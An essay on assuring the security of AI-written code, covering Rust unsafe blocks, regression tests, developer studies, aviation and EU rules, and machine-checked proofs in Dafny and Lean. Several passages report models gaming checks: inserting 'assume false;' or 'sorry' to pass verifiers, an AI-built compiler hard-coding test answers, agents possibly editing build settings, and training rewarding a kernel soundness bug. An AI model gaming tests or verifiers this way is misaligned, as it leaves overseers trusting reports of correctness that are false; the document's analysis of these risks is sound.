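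About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in `unsafe` blocks. At Google's rate for C and C++, that much code would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws. Vander Stoep isn't sure why the real number is so much lower, but he suggests that `unsafe` leaves most of Rust's checks on, that programmers wrap these blocks in safe interfaces, and that reviewers look at them more closely. The last reason might not apply to a project where a model writes `unsafe` blocks and nobody reads them. A project that wants a guarantee can forbid the model to use `unsafe`, or have a person review every use. The rule also has to be somewhere the model can't edit, since an agent told to make a build succeed might change the build settings to do it.

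Rules for new code do not fix existing code. In November 2026, Google patched a flaw in Android that an attacker could exploit without the user touching the phone. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) describes it as a memory error in a C++ file that dates from about 2017 and creates preview images. The flaw affected every supported version of Android, and 43.6% of active devices run versions too old to receive the patch.

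The hardest limit is that someone must be able to state the rule in a form a computer can check. "Never use memory after releasing it" applies to every program, but "only a note's owner may read it" is specific to one website. No compiler will reject the search function that returned everyone's private notes, because the programming language has no rules about notes or owners.

Sometimes a project can add the rule itself. The PostgreSQL database lets a developer attach a condition to a table:

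```sql
ALTER TABLE notes ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_notes ON notes
    USING (owner = current_setting('app.user_id')::int);
```

The database then adds the condition to every query, so the careless search function would return only the current user's notes, as would any function a model writes later. The application still has to set `app.user_id` correctly for each request and must not connect as the table's owner, because PostgreSQL exempts the owner by default. The developer has to get a few lines right instead of hundreds of endpoints. But somebody must first know that notes are private, and a more complicated rule, such as who may approve a refund after a manager has left, may not fit into a condition on a table.

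### Patched flaws that come back

People also repeat mistakes after correcting them. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. Stone (2022), a member of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, examined the 18 zero-days that researchers had detected and disclosed in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of previously patched flaws, and four of those were variants of zero-days from the year before. For the whole year, Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or 41%. Her figure for 2020, in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, was 25%.

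In several cases, the developers blocked the published attack without fixing its cause, and attackers reached the same flaw another way. In one iPhone component, the fix checked that a size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum.

These percentages aren't comparable with Kabanov's share of solutions that brought back an old vulnerability. Stone's figures are shares of the flaws that attackers used and someone noticed, and attackers have good reason to study old patches. Kabanov's figures come from a benchmark of past mistakes. Both show that publishing a fix doesn't stop the flaw from returning, but they can't show whether people or models repeat old mistakes more often.

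Stone also found two flaws that had returned after a repair, and Stone (2022) reconstructed the whole history of one of them, in Safari's browser engine, WebKit. When a web page changes its entry in the browser's history, WebKit can release the memory that held the old entry. In 2013, a researcher showed that a page could make WebKit release an entry that WebKit was still using. The developers made the code count everything using an entry, so that the entry would stay in memory until nothing needed it. They fixed every route to the flaw, not just the one the researcher had reported, and added a test.

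In December 2016, another developer tidying up the code replaced the counted reference with a plain one, in a commit that touched 95 files. This removed the protection on one code path. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by the time Apple fixed it again in January 2022.

The 2013 test didn't catch this. When Stone ran it on the vulnerable version, nothing crashed, because the test used the original route, where other protections from 2013 still worked. A regression test (a test for a previously fixed flaw, rerun on every new version) shows that one attack still fails, but the developers wanted WebKit never to use an entry after releasing it, on any route. C++ allows both kinds of reference, so the compiler accepted the change. Safe Rust is designed to reject a plain reference that might outlive the thing it refers to.

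### Evidence that disappears when a model rewrites the code

Regression tests are still worth having in a long-lived program. Most changes leave most of the code alone, so if an old flaw returns, it is reasonable to guess that the old attack will work again. After ten years, the tests also form a record of mistakes people made with that program.

A model can replace the whole program in minutes, which changes what the old evidence is worth.

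| Evidence about the old program | After a model rewrites it |
|---|---|
| Type checks and build rules | The project runs them again, and they mean as much as before |
| Sound analysis | The project runs it again, but someone may have to deal with new false alarms |
| Regression tests | The project runs them again, but they target the old program's mistakes |
| A person's review | Doesn't apply to the new code |
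| Years of use without an incident | Don't apply to the new code |

Suppose `unpack` has a regression test that extracts an archive containing `../../etc/passwd` and checks that no file appears outside the folder. A rewritten version might pass this test but create empty directories outside the folder, as Python's own module did in 2026. The old code never did this, so nobody wrote a test for it.

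Human programmers lose the same evidence when they rewrite a program from scratch, which is one reason experienced engineers are reluctant to do it. Rewriting with a model takes so little effort that a team may do it every week without thinking of it as a rewrite. To keep its earlier reviews useful, the team can have the model make small changes to the existing code and send only those changes for review.

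### Programmers with and without an assistant

If AI assistants made people write much worse code, that might be a reason to demand more evidence about that code. Early trials disagreed on whether they do. In Sandoval and colleagues' trial with 58 students, an assistant raised the rate of critical bugs by at most 10% and, according to Mousavi and colleagues' summary, made the programs work better. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave security tasks to 47 students and professionals, and those with an assistant did significantly worse. Both assistants used Codex, then the name of an early OpenAI model. In a third trial, by Asare and colleagues, 25 people wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot on a complex problem but not on a simpler one.

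The trials may disagree because their tasks differed and their groups were small. They are also dated, since the assistants used far weaker models than those of 2026.

Mousavi and colleagues' trial is more recent, though its version of Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which is also old. They recruited 44 professional developers and gave each two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to get a user's permission to read the number of unread messages in a Gmail account. The developers knew that the researchers would judge security as well as function.

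With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers wrote working code for the Gmail task, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But nobody in either group wrote a fully secure program for either task. On the encrypted connection task, 19 of the 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of the 22 with it allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol or failed to specify a version.

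Since everyone failed the overall security test, the trial can't show which group came closer to passing, and the differences on individual mistakes were too small to mean much. It does show that unaided professionals are a low standard to compare a model with. Few developers in either group noticed that their solutions were insecure. On the connection task, three without Copilot and one with it said so.

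Developers who had used the libraries before made somewhat fewer mistakes with the encryption protocol, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), another study of developers with AI assistants, also found that years of experience didn't reliably predict how well they handled security.

None of the 44 programs for the connection task checked that the server's certificate, a digital identity document, belonged to the server they were trying to reach. Without this check, an attacker who holds a valid certificate for some other site can intercept the connection. Java's low-level connection class skips the check unless the programmer turns it on, whereas its class for ordinary secure web requests does it automatically. When Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices, it added the missing check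 in 42% of cases. Turning the check on by default in the low-level class would probably have protected nearly everyone, whether or not they used Copilot.

### What aviation standards ask for

Regulators want evidence about the software in passenger aircraft before they approve it. The main standard for this is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It requires evidence about how the developers specified, wrote and checked the program. It doesn't set a failure rate for software, because nobody could run enough tests to confirm a rate as low as passenger aircraft need. The number of objectives that developers must meet depends on the harm a failure could do, from 71 for software whose failure could cause a crash (Level A) to none for software whose failure wouldn't affect safety.

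The developers have to write down what the software must do and link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also have to link the code back to the requirements, so that every part of the program has a reason to be there. The tests come from the requirements and include abnormal inputs. At Level A, someone other than the author has to do many of the checks.

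The developers also measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. For Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program accepts an archive entry only if it is inside the folder and is either a file or a directory. Four tests are enough, out of eight possible combinations:

| Inside the folder | File | Directory | Accepted |
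|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the entry is inside the folder, the first and third only in "file", and the last two only in "directory". In each pair, the two rows have different outcomes.

This kind of coverage can't reveal a condition that the programmer left out. The original `unpack` function checks only whether an entry is a file, so an archive with one file and one directory exercises that decision fully without exposing the path traversal. A tester would look for that flaw only if the requirements said the program must not write outside the folder. DO-178C is also mainly about accidents. A separate standard, DO-326A, covers deliberate attacks on aircraft systems.

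Nearly all of this evidence would be just as strong if a language model had written the code. DO-178C has rules for tools that generate code. Developers can either check the tool's output as they would check a person's work or qualify the tool, which at Level A means developing it about as rigorously as the flight software itself. Engineers have qualified conventional code generators because they can specify what code a generator should produce from each input. Qualifying a language model would require something close to the generator claim, so its code would have to go through the ordinary checks.

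The author matters for the independence requirement, which assumes that a second person is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. If the same model writes the code and the tests, it may misread a requirement the same way both times, and the code will then pass the tests despite the mistake. Using a different model for the tests helps less than one might hope, given how often the agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment failed on the same inputs.

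### What European law asks for

The rules for most products are much looser. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software sold in the EU, from smart locks to mobile apps, and its stated aim is products "with fewer vulnerabilities". Its Annex I, which Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces, requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", but only "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

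The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions", so a flaw that can be exploited only in a laboratory may not count. The Act doesn't define "known". A company that never looked for flaws would know of none, but Annex I also requires regular tests and reviews. As AI reviewers report more flaws, manufacturers will know of more and will have to work out which ones an attacker could use in practice.

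The Act has been in force since 10 December 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, but its duties start later. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to start reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting on 11 September 2026. The rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities and most of the Act's other provisions apply from 11 December 2027.

These duties don't depend on who or what wrote the code. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and sells it under their own name, so a company can't pass the responsibility to a model. The Act also covers "substantial modifications", which are later changes that affect whether a product meets the requirements. A company that lets a model rewrite a product it has already sold may have to show again that the new version complies.

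## Machine-checked proof of model-written code

Type checkers and sound analysers mostly enforce general rules, such as never using memory after releasing it. A program verifier can also enforce a rule specific to one program. Someone writes a specification, a person or a model supplies a proof that the code meets it, and the verifier checks the proof. The specification could require that `unpack` never writes outside its folder, or that only a note's owner can read it.

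### The largest number in a list

Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in. This Dafny method returns the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
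    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must be true when the method starts. An empty list has no largest number, so the list's length, written `|a|`, must be above zero. Dafny rejects any call to `Max` unless it can prove that the list has at least one item.

The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must be true when the method returns. The result `m` must be at least as large as every item and must be one of the items. These two lines define "the largest number" without specifying how to find it.

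There are infinitely many lists, so Dafny can't try them all. It uses the loop invariants instead, which are statements that must be true before the loop starts and after every pass. The main one is that `m` is at least as large as the first `i` items. When the loop starts, `i` is 1 and `m` is the first item, so this is true. Each pass then has to keep it true:

$$\text{if } a[k] \le m \text{ for all } k < i, \text{ then } a[k] \le \max(m, a[i]) \text{ for all } k < i + 1.$$

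The loop stops when `i` reaches the length of the list. At that point "the first `i` items" means all of them, so the invariant becomes the first postcondition.

Dafny turns each of these steps into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, the solver that OpenAI's Codex Security also uses. If Z3 proves that no values make the formula false, the step holds for every list. Dafny also checks that `a[0]` and `a[i]` refer to positions that exist in the list and that the loop eventually ends.

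If the programmer types `a[i] < m` by mistake, the first pass over the list `[2, 5]` leaves `m` at 2, although the second item is 5. The invariant is then false, so Dafny reports an error. It also reports one if someone deletes the main invariant from the correct version, because it uses only what the invariants state about a loop to check the code after it. A verifier can therefore reject correct code that lacks a good enough proof, so it does not contradict Rice's theorem.

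Verus, a verifier for Rust, also relies on a solver. Lean, a programming language and tool for checking mathematics, instead represents a proof as an explicit chain of logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one.

### Why it doesn't matter who wrote the code

If a verifier accepts program $P$ with specification $S$, then

$$\text{for all inputs } a, \ \text{if } \text{pre}_S(a) \text{ then } \text{post}_S(a, P(a)).$$

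As with any sound check, this statement includes neither the author nor the request. A model may have written the loop and the invariants, perhaps after 50 failed attempts, but the accepted proof is as valid as a mathematician's. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that a human or a machine can construct the proof, because a small trusted checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of language models for this reason. A hallucinated proof does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

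Tests are easier to cheat than machine-checked proofs. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that a 100,000-line C compiler Anthropic built with AI agents contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite. A version of `Max` with hard-coded answers for 20 lists could pass tests on those lists, but Dafny would reject it.

The formula does depend on the specification $S$, so the guarantee is only as good as that specification.

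### Where bugs remained in verified software

People were proving real software correct long before models could help. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that the microkernel's 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. According to the seL4 website, this also rules out whole classes of error, including buffer overflows. Kleppmann says the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day for each line of C.

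The original proof's trusted base, meaning everything it assumed to be correct, consisted of the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the start-up code. The project later removed the compiler from the trusted base with a tool that checks the compiled program against the C code. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof still leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code and assumes that the hardware works as advertised. People have reviewed the unproved parts by hand, but the seL4 project acknowledges that those parts may still contain faults.

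A large random test of C compilers showed how much difference a proof can make. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

One of those compilers was CompCert, which is largely verified, but its wrong-code bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover. The paper, as quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), reports that CompCert had none of the middle-end bugs found in all the other compilers. (The middle end is the part of a compiler that makes a program faster.) By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version.

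Csmith later found another kind of fault in CompCert. In a comment on the blog post *Trust, But Verify*, someone who had evidently worked on the compiler mentions cases where its back end stopped with an internal error. These failures don't contradict CompCert's proof, which guarantees that any program the compiler produces behaves like the source code, but not that the compiler will always produce one.

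Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers work together. They found 16, some of which could crash a server or make it return wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the code connecting the verified part to the rest of the machine, according to a passage from the study quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves.

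Lecture notes on the paper, MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, point out that these programs depended on an unverified operating system to send their messages. If the operating system doesn't behave as the proof assumes, the conclusion may not hold.

It isn't always obvious which part of a product the proof covers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software disputes that, though its account gives only one side. Either way, a developer who installs a library also gets its unverified parts.

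### How well models write proofs

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether models could write code that provably met them. The experiments used the 10,868 specifications that passed quality checks. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after a failure. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Lean's lower rate may partly reflect a difference in tasks, since well over half of the Lean tasks came from a source that wasn't used for the other two languages.

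Models also used tricks to pass the verifier without a valid proof. In Dafny, the line `assume false;` makes the verifier accept a contradiction, from which anything follows, so every later check succeeds. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues had to search the models' answers for tricks like these, and a project that relies on proofs has to forbid them.

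Results improved quickly. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) let models search Lean's mathematical library and keep revising their work. With up to 50 calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested each stage of the work separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 scored highest on the four tasks below, with one attempt at each problem.

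| Task | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the code from an English description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from an English description | 57.2% |
| Write the proof, given the code and specification | 13.8% |
| Write all three from an English description | 6.8% |

On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate on proofs rose sharply, to 48.5%, when it could use error messages to revise each proof up to ten times. Its success rate on code fell from 97.5% to 77.4% when it received the formal specification instead of the English description. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen few examples of formal specifications paired with code.

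Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported a proof for every problem. The software translated the Rust code and its specification into Lean, producing 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. Lean's kernel accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check.

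Serbanuta and colleagues built this verifier. Their result isn't comparable with the 13.8% because Opus could submit each proof up to 40 times, run Lean freely between submissions, and look at proofs it had already finished. The extra attempts mattered a lot. When they gave Opus the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten.

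The translation is also part of the trusted base, because a valid proof about a wrongly translated specification would be worthless. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications, and Serbanuta and colleagues found no errors in the others they reviewed. But they reviewed only a sample of 40 from two groups totalling 178 specifications, so neither a test suite nor a reviewer checked the other 138.

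Proving that short programs meet a given specification no longer seems to be the main difficulty. This experiment didn't test the separate problem of writing the specification.

### Bugs around a verified compression library

A model has also helped to verify something closer to everyday software. De Moura, who created Lean, describes how his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. The result is called lean-zip. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original:

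$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d \quad \text{for all } d \text{ smaller than 1 gigabyte}.$$

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to find bugs in a program verified with Lean. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code had been verified, then had Claude attack the program with fuzzers. After 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs outside that code.

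One was in lean-zip's unverified code for reading ZIP file headers. A 156-byte file could have a header that listed its contents as several exabytes of data. The program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs while it runs. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$, but it does the addition in 64 bits, where numbers wrap around to zero after $2^{64} - 1$. If $n$ is $2^{64} - 1$, the sum comes out as

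$$(24 + 2^{64} - 1) \bmod 2^{64} = 23.$$

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and can write far more data than they can hold. A crafted ZIP file could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean up to that time. The theorem about compression assumed that the runtime worked.

The theorem is also limited to data produced by lean-zip's own `compress` function, whereas an attacker would supply a file made some other way. A pair of functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, although lean-zip has other proofs about the compressed format. The lack of memory errors is probably due in large part to Lean being memory-safe, not just to the proofs.

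### A proof that 0 = 1

Kleppmann argues that a proof checker is so small that getting an invalid proof past it is "virtually impossible". But in July 2026, someone published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is false. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepted it because of a bug.

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 equals 1. Any statement can be proved from a false one, so the bug could also have produced a "proof" that the original `unpack` function is safe. To exploit it, an attacker needed to run a malicious program inside Lean, for example by hiding it in a library that the project uses. De Moura submitted a fix on the day another researcher identified the bug, but he commented, "This is going to keep happening", because models are good at finding such flaws.

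Independent checkers can fail on the same input, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Lean (2026) lists several versions of the kernel by different authors, and argues that disagreements between them can expose bugs that no version would catch alone. But one of those checkers, Nanoda, accepted the false Collatz proof too.

A bug in the proof checker's kernel matters more when models write the proofs than when people do. A mathematician who found a proof that 0 equals 1 would report it, but if a model's training rewards every proof the checker accepts, exploiting the bug earns the same reward as an honest proof. Even so, a kernel bug is much easier to handle than bugs spread across thousands of programs, because one repair fixes it for everyone, and users can then recheck their old proofs.

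### Valid proofs of very little

Even a perfect checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often "verified" code had a specification worth proving.

They began with a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and Dafny translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, ten times per problem. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that didn't refer to the separate specification, and only 1.9% had one that did.

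Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results more than the method. The example in the original prompt has no postcondition. In place of a specification, it has `expect` statements that give the right answers for a few inputs, and the model copied that pattern. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. It had still proved some properties of the accepted programs, such as that their loops end and that they never read past the end of a list, but it hadn't proved that they gave the right answers.

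Of the 1,640 programs, 92.6% passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, but only 1,270 (77.4%) passed a stricter set. At least 355 programs therefore passed Dafny's checks but failed the stricter tests.

On two harder sets of problems, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the programs, but only 2.7% and 2.3% of those tied their proof to the separate specification. The share with any postcondition rose to about 10%.

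A specification can be meaningful without referring to anything else, as Vempaty and colleagues point out. Their check rejects meaningful postconditions such as `ensures r == 2 * x` because they contain no reference, and it accepts a reference to a specification that is always true. The 94.7% with no postcondition is therefore stronger evidence that little had been proved than the 1.9%, which measures how the programs were organised.

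One of their examples is a specification for the largest number in a list that any non-negative answer satisfies. In Dafny it would look something like this:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(a: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(a, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The method wrongly returns 0 on `[5, 3, 7]`, but Dafny accepts the program because 0 is not negative. The postcondition also refers to a separate specification with a reassuring name.

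This specification is too strict as well as too weak. The largest number in `[-5, -3]` is −3, so a correct method would break the rule, and Dafny would reject it. A model that kept revising its code until Dafny accepted it would have to replace a correct program with a wrong one. The table shows which programs each specification would allow for non-empty lists.

| Specification | Correct program | Always returns 0 | Adds up the sizes of all the numbers, ignoring minus signs |
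|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not negative | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| The result is at least as large as every item | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| The result is at least as large as every item and is in the list | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. On a set of basic Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems from VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 verified programs (14.8%) failed. Poor specifications could explain these failures, but some could also be due to mistakes in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests.

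A direct check of the specifications gave a worse result. Xie and colleagues had built a tool that turns a postcondition into a small program and tests whether that program accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Vempaty and colleagues applied it, along with a check of the preconditions, to the 1,316 LeetCode programs that were verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) had a specification that passed. For the rest, the proof didn't establish that the program worked, even though it had passed the hidden tests.

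All of these results come from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may write better specifications.

### When a model writes the specification

If a model writes the specification from the user's request, the wording of the request can again affect the guarantee. The proof still holds for every input to the program, but the model samples the specification, like the code, from a distribution that depends on the request.

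Suppose someone asks a model to "unpack every file in the archive into this folder". A natural postcondition is that each file's contents end up at the path made from the folder and the file's name:

$$\text{for every file } e \text{ in the archive}, \ \text{contents}(\text{folder}/e.\text{name}) = e.\text{data}.$$

The original, vulnerable `unpack` satisfies this postcondition, as long as it has permission to write and no two files have the same destination. If a file is called `../../etc/passwd`, the postcondition requires the program to overwrite the list of user accounts. The repaired function refuses to do that, so a verifier would accept the vulnerable version and reject the safe one. If the request had included "and nowhere else", the model might have written a postcondition that ruled out the flaw.

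No one seems to have published an experiment that rewords requests and compares the specifications that models write from them. The closest evidence is from VeriContest, where ten models wrote specifications from the same English descriptions, with success rates from 0.4% to 57.2%. Human experts had reviewed the benchmark's own specifications, but 60 still had postconditions that allowed wrong answers. In one problem, the task is to find the first and last positions of a number in a list, or return −1 for each if the number is absent. Its specification would have accepted positions −9 and −8.

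An experiment on rewording would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could take the requests that Vallez and colleagues reworded, have a model write a specification for each version, and use a verifier to check whether the specifications are equivalent. Xie and colleagues already compare two preconditions this way, by proving that each implies the other. They found that models couldn't yet do this reliably for postconditions, so some comparisons would need test cases or a human reader.

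A project can avoid the problem for its most important rules by writing them once, separately from any request. If every program that unpacks an archive must satisfy the rule "creates, changes or deletes nothing outside the folder", the user's wording can't weaken it. The model can still write the rest of the specification, and a mistake there might make the program useless without letting it write outside the folder.

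Reading a model's specification is another safeguard, but it may take nearly as much effort as reading the code. The median VeriContest problem has 26 lines of specification for 33 lines of code. The specification can be much shorter than the code when it states a simple property of a large program, as with lean-zip's theorem about compression.

Some vulnerabilities also lie outside the usual kind of specification. Claude 4 Sonnet's `verify_password()` gave the right answers, but its speed revealed which usernames existed. Proving its answers correct would not have ruled out this leak. De Moura notes that proofs about timing require a more detailed description of how the program runs on the machine.

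### Whether proof will become routine

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports that people still disagreed considerably about whether proof is practical outside a few expensive, critical projects. Kleppmann thinks proof is rare because, for most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving that there are none, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He expects models to change this by making proofs cheap, and he would then prefer proved code from a model to unproved code from a person.

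ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a program that its author wrote in Lean to decompress Zstandard files. Models proved that the program builds one of its tables correctly, using about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. By contrast, the engineers who built seL4 spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

According to the same post, the models had to change the code to make it easier to prove, and the finished program ran ten times slower than the standard one. An attempt to prove that fast assembly code matched Lean functions worked only for tiny examples. Proofs may also become harder to produce as programs grow, because a change to one precise specification can force changes in everything that depends on it.

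De Moura acknowledges that a compression library is much simpler than a database, and that AI can't yet prove Anthropic's C compiler correct. He argues that larger systems will become manageable if engineers prove each component separately and then combine them. The connections between components would need specifications too, since many of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found occurred where verified code met other software.

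If proofs do become easy to produce, they would suit programs that models rewrite often. The specification still applies after a rewrite makes the old review obsolete, so a model can write a new proof and the verifier can check it without anyone reading the new code.

Someone still has to write the specification, and Kleppmann agrees that the difficulty will shift to this step. He thinks models can help by translating between English and formal language, and that the risk of losing meaning in translation is manageable. Vempaty and colleagues' results suggest that this risk is substantial, at least with Opus 4.7.

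De Moura suggests using a simple, slow program as the specification. A person and a model write a version that is obviously correct, then the model writes a faster one and proves that both always give the same result. To find the largest number in a list, for example, the simple version could sort the list and take the last item. This works well when people can easily recognise a correct program. But many programmers would have considered the first version of `unpack` obviously correct, and a faster program proved equivalent to it would also overwrite `/etc/passwd`.
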